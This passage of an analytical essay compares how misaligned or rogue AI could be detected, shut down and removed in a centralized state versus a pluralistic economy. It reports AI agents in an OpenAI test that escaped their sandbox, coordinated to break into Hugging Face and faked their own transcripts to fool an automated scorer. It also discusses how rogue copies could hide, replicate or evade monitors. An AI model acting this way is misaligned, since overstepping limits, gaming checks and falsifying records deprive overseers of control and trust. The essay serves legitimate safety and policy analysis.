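In other ways, network hardware is easier to remove than AI. An inspector can see whether an antenna is gone. A carrier would have to buy and install a new one to reverse the removal, whereas a firm that deleted an open-weight model could download it again within hours. The carriers also kept their engineers and needed only different equipment. A firm that had replaced its loan officers with AI would need to hire and train people, which might take as long as rebuilding a phone network.

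The programme suggests that a government can get many firms to withdraw something together if it orders them to and covers their costs. An AI ban might be harder to carry out, because a manufacturer that gave up AI could lose its customers to a foreign competitor that kept it, whereas a rural American phone company doesn't lose customers to foreign carriers that still use Huawei equipment.

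## Can AI systems that have spread across many networks be found and shut off?

The carriers that replaced Huawei equipment knew which masts it was on. AI models can be much harder to locate. A hosted model is the easiest to find, because its provider has to know where it runs. An open-weight model may be on thousands of machines whose owners haven't told anyone they have it. A rogue AI that copies itself could be running on machines without their owners' knowledge.

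### A law requiring an off switch

A provider can stop a hosted model by refusing its customers' requests, if it has built the means to do so and is willing to use them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is meant to guarantee both. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to turn these duties into rules and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

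The department could order a company to act once it had determined that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include cases where an AI system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than officials, would carry out the order, and the government would then check that it had.

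On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends in January, because otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The bill covers only models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies only to companies that offer those models to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The department could change these definitions, but as written they exclude copies of open-weight models that people run themselves. They also exclude incidents during structured tests. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI's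 models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, began in such a test with an unreleased model.

An emergency order would also require the company to preserve the model's weights, the files of numbers that determine how it behaves. Investigators would need the weights to learn what went wrong. But someone could also use them to restart the model, so a stop order under this law would not by itself keep the model shut off.

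Critics doubt the law would help in an emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use it immediately against problems such as cyber intrusions. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. That second point is speculative, but the first is stronger because officials can't order a shutdown until they know which model is responsible.

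### How fast a provider can stop a model

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of a working off switch. *Control Room* describes a system, announced on November 9, 2026, that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Every research job has an ID number. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that ID still has permission. To stop the job, Control Room cancels the permission. This can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests.

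The job's program may keep running after that, but it gets nothing more from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The switch therefore works even if the program ignores an instruction to stop. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI's public services, which run on more centralized equipment, already had separate tools for taking models offline.

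The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring system orders the shutdown. In September an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Control Room would have made the shutdown quicker, but staff would still have had to decide whether to order one.

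OpenAI has tried to shorten that stage as well. TechSpot reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and that staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. These limits still allow up to an hour, about a hundred times as long as the shutdown. A misaligned system that nobody suspects can run for years, even if the off switch works well.

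Shutting down a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. If a provider switched off a bank's lending model, the bank would still hold the bad loans the model had approved, and any passwords the model had passed to another system would still work. A copy made beforehand would also keep running. Semafor reports that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off switches.

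An order to one provider also doesn't affect the others, so the bank could switch to a rival's model, which might have the same fault. In the invented economy, a few orders might stop most of the hosted models if the providers were all in one country, but a provider abroad would have less reason to fear an American fine.

Providers sometimes pause their own models. When a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways, OpenAI paused access to it until the safeguards had been improved. But that model was in limited internal use, and a provider would find it much harder to pause one that thousands of firms relied on to pay their staff.

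### Models on other people's machines

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, removing it requires every owner to delete it, willingly or not. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what governments would need for a coordinated halt, and distinguishes the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict the running of existing models. Limits on training don't stop a dangerous model that is already in use, so governments have to control the chips it runs on.

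Barnett and colleagues also graded how ready each measure was in 2025. "High" means no technical obstacles remain, "medium" means the measure needs significant effort, and "low" means it has no working prototype or important details are still undefined. The grades are preliminary estimates, and the table gives a selection.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspect data centres | High |
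| Monitor or restrict chips at data centres | High |
| Limit the release of open-weight models | High |
| Gather AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Build chips that report their own location | Low |
| Make models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |

The measures that are ready either apply to data centres or have to be taken before a model is released. Those that might control a copy on someone's own computer are the least developed. Barnett and colleagues conclude that every plan they examined needs substantial control over AI chips, and that models could become impossible to control if they spread. They want governments to start tracking chips soon because, in the forecasts they cite, the world's AI computing power grows tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

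The weights of hosted models need protection too, because a stolen model is as hard to recall as an open-weight one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that governments strengthen this protection.

However, the copies that control an economy are usually not the hardest to find. A firm that uses an open-weight model to approve thousands of loans probably runs it in a data centre, pays for the computing and has staff who know about it. A hobbyist's copy may stay hidden, but it doesn't control lending. A government could also take away the models' authority without locating them, for instance by refusing to enforce loan contracts that no person had approved, though some firms would cheat. In the invented economy, the main difficulty would still be getting eight thousand firms and thirty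 governments to act, rather than finding the machines.

### When a rogue AI copies itself

Most people would gladly delete a self-copying rogue AI if they knew it was on their computers. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing copies through their internet addresses. At best, investigators would find them in a few data centres, but there could be many copies on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of machines that hackers control without their owners' knowledge. Barnett and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down the system in that case. Investigators would also have to establish whose AI it was, which participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise saw as a key need.

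Governments could try to slow the spread. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI to rent computers or earn money. Public campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with it.

If that failed, more drastic measures might remain. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which the AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

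One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in the electronics below. At peak strength, about 50,000 volts per metre, a pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But each explosion would produce more than three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, and a larger bomb would add little. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out in time because the atmosphere needs to recover between them.

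Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may offer similar shielding. The power grid is more vulnerable, so the pulses might cut off the AI's electricity, but they would also cut off power to hospitals and to anyone trying to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

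Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people than a nuclear war, but it might not stop the AI either. If the largest backbone networks all withdrew the routes they advertise to other networks, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks are probably based outside the United States, so the US government would struggle to control them all at once. It has more influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate the system's 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

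Governments could also cut physical connections. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. By one estimate, 50 to 70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. But private links and satellites would remain, and they might be enough for a rogue AI to keep communicating. All these methods would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete its copies without using the internet.

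The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would instead search for copies and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices. However, a hunter might need as much independence as its target to win, and with that much independence it could become a second rogue AI.

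Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan their responses together in advance and concentrate on prevention. The study is preliminary and considers only what one country could do in a hurry. Governments that had prepared together could probably do better, for example by all searching their own networks at the same time.

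### When people know where the AI is

Vermeer left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to data centres, because they could not reach an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer says such measures would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse where people can identify specific targets. They would therefore work against a concentrated system. If Arvenia's AI runs in three known buildings, people can cut the power to all three and disconnect any backup generators. Barnett and colleagues also say that shutting down AI systems is technically relatively straightforward when the systems are confined to data centres.

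This is a large advantage for the centralized state, although neither paper compares states with economies. It depends on people being able to reach the buildings, which Arvenia's police and drones would try to prevent, and on the AI staying there. A system that runs a state could use embassies, state-owned companies and foreign bank accounts to place copies abroad, and a single command could start the copying everywhere. A purchasing system at a furniture maker would have far fewer ways to do this. Arvenia's AI could therefore start copying itself just as people began to act against it, so they would need to cut its outside connections before they cut its power, or at the same time.

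### Size makes a rogue AI easier to find

Powerful AI needs a lot of computing power, which makes a large number of rogue copies harder to hide. Suppose each copy needs a server that draws 10 kilowatts. Ten copies might pass unnoticed in an office building, but 10,000 would draw 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. If they were all in one place, the electricity company would know about the demand. If they were on 10,000 separate sites, each would be less conspicuous, but any of the 10,000 owners might notice a slow server or a high bill.

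The table assumes, for illustration, that people have a 1% chance each month of finding any given copy, that discoveries are independent, and that the AI makes no new copies.

| Hidden copies | Chance that people find none in a year | Average number found in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 30% | 1 |
| 100 | about 6 in a million | 11 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1,136 |

People would almost certainly discover that the larger populations existed, but nearly nine-tenths of the copies would still be running at the end of the year. The outcome would be much better if finding one copy led to others, for instance because many copies paid for computing from the same account. Copies would be harder to find if they never communicated, since investigators can trace communication, but then they couldn't do much together.

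Replication makes it harder to find and shut off every copy of an AI system. If investigators found about 1% of the copies each month, the population would still grow if the remaining copies increased by slightly more than 1% a month. If investigators found 20% each month, they would need about three and a half years to reduce 10,000 copies to one without replication, or six years if the remaining copies increased by 10% each month. Investigators would therefore benefit from limiting the AI's access to new computers as well as searching for it.

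A rogue AI could reduce its risk of being found by staying small, but a few hidden copies could not run a country's banks and ministries. To control an economy, they would have to expand or persuade people to give them more computing power, and either would make them easier to notice. They could also stay hidden and wait, which may become easier with time because better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

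A country could make hidden copies easier to find without putting all its AI under one command. The eight thousand firms in the invented economy could keep choosing their own models but run them in a few hundred registered data centres, which is close to what Barnett and colleagues mean by centralizing computing. Each data centre could have manual power switches that no software can override. Any large AI workload elsewhere would then be suspicious. This arrangement would leave the economy somewhat more vulnerable to attacks and power cuts, and if a misaligned AI gained control of the government, it would also gain the register of data centres and perhaps the power to switch off its rivals.

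## In which system would misaligned control be noticed sooner?

People search for hidden copies of an AI system, or order a provider to shut one down, only after they suspect that AI is doing harm. They have to notice that something is wrong and trace it to the right system. More people might notice a problem in the pluralistic economy, but Arvenia has fewer systems that could be causing it.

### What reaches the ruler

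An inspector in Arvenia would know where to look, because one AI system makes the decisions and its records sit in a handful of data centres. A fault in the police's copy probably exists in the treasury's copy too, so one good investigation could establish whether the AI is misaligned across the whole country. But somebody has to want an investigation, and rulers like Arvenia's president tend to hear little bad news.

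The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less honestly they speak, so the ruler can't tell real supporters from pretenders. Fear also gives officials a reason to hide failures. In 1958, Chinese officials under pressure to show that collective farming worked reported a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was nearer 200 million. The government took grain from villages based on the inflated figures, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

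A little dishonesty at each level can keep a ruler ignorant. If a warning has to pass through five levels of officials, and each level has an 80% chance of passing it on, it has about a 33% chance of reaching the top. If fear cuts the chance at each level to 50%, only about 3% of warnings get through.

Arvenia has replaced most of these officials with software that has no career to protect, so an honest AI system might tell the president more than any minister would. But a misaligned one could hide far more than frightened officials can, because human liars rarely coordinate well. For example, a governor may inflate the harvest while the railway office records half-empty grain trains. Arvenia's AI system writes both reports and can make them agree. It also has a motive to do so, because a damaging report could lead to a plan to replace it, and it treats any such plan as disorder.

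Censorship could mislead the president even without deliberate deception. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained language models on Chinese-language text from Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that follows Chinese censorship rules, and from Wikipedia, which China blocks. The word "democracy" was closer to "stability" in the Wikipedia model and closer to "chaos" in the Baidu one. These models were much simpler than today's, but an AI system that learned about Arvenia from censored newspapers and cautious citizens might sincerely report that people were content.

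Outsiders can check some of a state's claims without its help. Luis Martínez, in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), compared reported economic growth with satellite measurements of night-time light and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. That method can't show whether a ruler ordered the exaggeration or was fooled by it. Arvenia's neighbours might likewise see that the official figures were false without learning whether the president or the AI system had falsified them.

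### Many observers, small harms

In a pluralistic economy, no single office can suppress a warning. A rival firm may profit by exposing a competitor's faulty system. Customers can complain, courts can force a company to hand over its records, and journalists and researchers can investigate without the company's permission. If 50 such observers each had a 5% chance per year of finding and publicizing a problem, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be 92%. With ten observers, it would be 40%. Their chances would be less independent if they all used the same AI model to search their data.

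Employees can also raise an alarm by leaving. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and publicly criticized the company's safety culture, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. An Arvenian official who did the same would probably face police action.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a single observer may see too little to notice a problem. In the invented economy, AI systems steer credit away from companies where people still make the decisions. Suppose banks normally refuse 20% of loan applications and the AI systems raise this to 20.5%. A bank with 10,000 applications a year would refuse about 2,050 instead of 2,000. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 40 in either direction, so the bank would see nothing odd. A regulator with the records of 400 such banks would see about 20,000 extra refusals,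 while chance would typically move the combined total by only about 800.

Even then, the regulator would not know the cause, because a mild recession could produce the same pattern. The best test would be to compare these banks with others where people still make the decisions. The half-point gap would stand out clearly if 20 of those banks were left, but it could easily be chance if there were only one. The evidence therefore gets weaker as AI spreads, and gradual disempowerment could remove the last useful comparison before anyone thought to make it.

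Something similar has happened with petrol prices. Pricing software became widely available to German filling stations in 2017. Assad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), found that stations which adopted it raised their profit margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Nobody had published a list of adopters, so the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. A driver would have noticed at most a slightly higher bill. Outsiders took about three years to find the effect, and could do so only because Germany requires filling stations to report their prices.

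### The attack on Hugging Face

A sudden attack is much easier to notice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on a test of hacking skill. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

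The agents started that board on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to 13, mostly over a weekend. They obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded actions and reports no evidence that the intruder altered the company's public models or datasets.

OpenAI's technical report and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describe the order in which the two companies learned what had happened.

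| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
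| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack by unknown AI agents |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

OpenAI had far more information than Hugging Face but took longer to understand what was happening. Its staff had seen warning signs about eight weeks before they made the connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not realize that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The hacking test probably made this harder, because agents in such a test are supposed to probe software, and strange activity is easy to explain away.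 Hugging Face did not need to know the agents' instructions, because nobody had permission to be in the systems they entered. Its monitoring, which uses AI to pick out serious alerts, flagged the break-in within days.

However, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were. On July 16 it did not know which model they used, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

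Having a separate victim therefore made discovery more likely, but was probably not essential. The July 19 alert came from activity on OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI would probably have caught its agents even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. Hugging Face did make the attack public before OpenAI knew about it, and it held a second set of records that OpenAI did not control.

Having several AI suppliers also helped. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. An Arvenian investigator might have no AI to use except the one under investigation.

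Other incidents show that separate victims don't always raise the alarm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during tests. Anthropic found all four by searching its own records and then told the organizations affected. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering files for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

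In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body running a hacking test, noticed that Claude Mythos 5 had acted beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute reported this in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These cases are too few to show how often victims detect attacks, and Hugging Face was unusually well equipped. A small furniture maker that lost its credit line would have no log of 17,000 actions to study. Still, the cases suggest that a sudden, harmful act would usually be noticed sooner in the economy, where the culprit and the victim often keep separate records. In Arvenia, if the police's copy of the AI system damaged the pension office, another copy of the same system would write the pension office's record of the damage.

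### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

They showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would also check how they had got their test answers. People had generally assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours of finding one another. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

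The investigators also found that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions, with faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only fakes that were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' written reasoning suggests that the fakes were meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. Even so, this is a real case of AI systems tampering with the evidence others would use to judge them, which is what an inspector in Arvenia would have most reason to fear.

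The investigation depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the period under review, which left out the early signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The investigation also didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the third, they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and substantially revised their findings. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published.

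The amount of evidence was also a problem. Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis to find the passages worth reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports Cotra's view that the model did not deceive the investigators, though they had no way to confirm this.

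Inspectors investigating Arvenia would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. An AI system that runs every ministry would produce more records in a day than a team of people could read in years, so the inspectors would need AI help. They would do better to use an AI from a different developer and to test it first on records with known faults.

### Blaming the right culprit

Noticing an attack can make matters worse if people blame the wrong party. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that if the same agents had come from a Chinese company, the result "would be an international crisis". For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public could not have ruled out that the agents came from a Chinese company.

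RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise on this problem four times in 2025 and reported on it that October. About 50 people, a third of them current or former US officials and the rest mostly policy analysts, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario for the first half of the two-hour exercise, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, 26 people had died in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

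The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess could drive away the partner it needed most.

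Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But fear of another attack pushed the players towards more aggressive options, so a government might not wait for better evidence.

In the second half, set a week later, the organizers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The exercise therefore shows why attribution matters, but not how long attribution would take or whether a government would believe the finding. It also reflects what these players thought they would do in a scenario RAND wrote with a rogue AI in mind.

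Attribution should be easier when one system is responsible. If Arvenia's pensions stop, its courts change their rulings and its drones move to the border, investigators can check all three decisions against one system's records and test one model to see whether it repeats them. In the economy, three strange events might come from three models, one model under three brand names, a human fraud, or interactions between several harmless systems. The players noted that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks, some of whom might not want to admit their part. The OpenAI agents were a relatively easy case because they came from one company, which kept records and came forward. If someone had run an open-weight model on rented computers, there might have been no provider with records to compare.

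Observers can know which system gave an order without knowing who wanted it. When Arvenia's drones move to the border, its neighbours will know that the AI system sent them. But they could wrongly believe that an aggressive president wanted the move, and threaten the one person who might have helped them remove the misaligned system.

### Checking AI companies from outside

Outside reviewers can look for misalignment before any attack occurs. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called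 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

This reassurance would not last as models improved. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, a more capable one with the same goals may not be.

The review was also fairly light, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no independent access to the models or the data behind it. They could find gaps in the argument and identify unsupported claims, but they could not discover a problem that Anthropic had missed or left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither and that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

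Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had much more access for a second review, of the risk from AI that automates AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

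Reviewers can also examine several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR (2026) considers regular checks of a whole company more promising than the usual practice of assessing each model at release. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a check at release would not have covered it.

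All these reviews relied on companies that agreed to them. Arvenia's president could let inspectors in with one order, and they could examine everything that mattered in one place. But the president could also send them home, and would probably ask the AI system for advice first. In the economy, a company that refused a review could not stop reviewers from studying its rivals. However, reviewers would mostly examine one company at a time, so they could find that each bank's lending system was only slightly biased and miss the combined effect of 400 such systems.

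## Are many firms' AI systems really independent of one another?

The 400 banks' lending systems might all have the same bias because they run the same model. A reviewer who found the bias at one bank would then have found it at every bank, but a customer who left one bank because of it would face it again at the next. A pluralistic economy lets people avoid a biased system only if the alternatives don't share its bias.

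### Ten firms and one flaw

Suppose ten firms each use an AI system that has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten systems are misaligned is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten firms use the same model, the chance is 10%, because all ten systems share any flaw in that model.

Real markets probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something all the developers share, such as training data, makes every system misaligned. If that doesn't happen, each system has an independent chance of about 5.3% of being misaligned, which keeps the total risk for any one system at 10%.

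| Ten systems | At least one misaligned | Six or more misaligned | All ten misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.015% | one in ten billion |
| Partly shared flaw | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Same model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In every row, one system in ten is misaligned on average. With independent systems, people would probably have to deal with some misalignment, but they would usually have at least eight trustworthy systems to replace the bad ones. With a single model, they would usually have no misalignment to deal with, but if that model were misaligned, they would have no trustworthy system to switch to.

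Adding more systems barely reduces the risk in the middle row, just as adding data centres barely reduces the risk from a software flaw they all share. With a thousand systems, the chance that all were misaligned would still be about 5%. The number of different models matters much more than the number of firms. If eight thousand firms chose among three independent models, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that every firm had a misaligned model would be one in a thousand.

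### Why firms choose the same model

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. Computer security researchers have long compared computers that run the same software to such a crop. Much of the recent work on this problem in AI starts from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when nothing goes wrong with the algorithm.

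In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a single supplier, whose algorithm is more accurate. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on a list that may contain a mistake, whereas if both use people, it gets the first choice from a separate ranking, unless the other firm has already hired that person. Under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it.

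The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that firms in a similar hiring market could lose and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. However, both papers are about the quality of hiring, and neither considers an algorithm that pursues its own goals. Firms can give up their independence through choices that are sensible for each of them, and this matters more for removing misaligned AI than the size of the loss.

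A firm may not know that it relies on the same model as other firms. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses British financial regulation, points out that companies building on the same few models acquire a shared dependency that none of them can see or fix on its own. A bank knows which model it uses, but it may not know which ones its competitors, insurer and auditor use. Because of similar worries about cloud computing, British regulators already have powers over suppliers that many financial firms depend on.

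### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Firms that buy from different developers might still get similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. In a set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

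Models from the same company agreed more often. The mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even when different companies had built the models. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but the result shows how people could be shut out of a market even when it has many separate employers. In the invented economy, one bank after another might likewise refuse credit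 to a company that kept people in charge.

Employers in the simulation made the best hires when each used a recent model from a different developer. These models' outputs were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their better accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Firms therefore have a good reason to keep choosing similar models.

Newer studies have found similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

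*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It suggests that the developers train on much of the same internet text, use similar human feedback and build on the same basic architecture. The correlations probably overstate the models' similarity, because the study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

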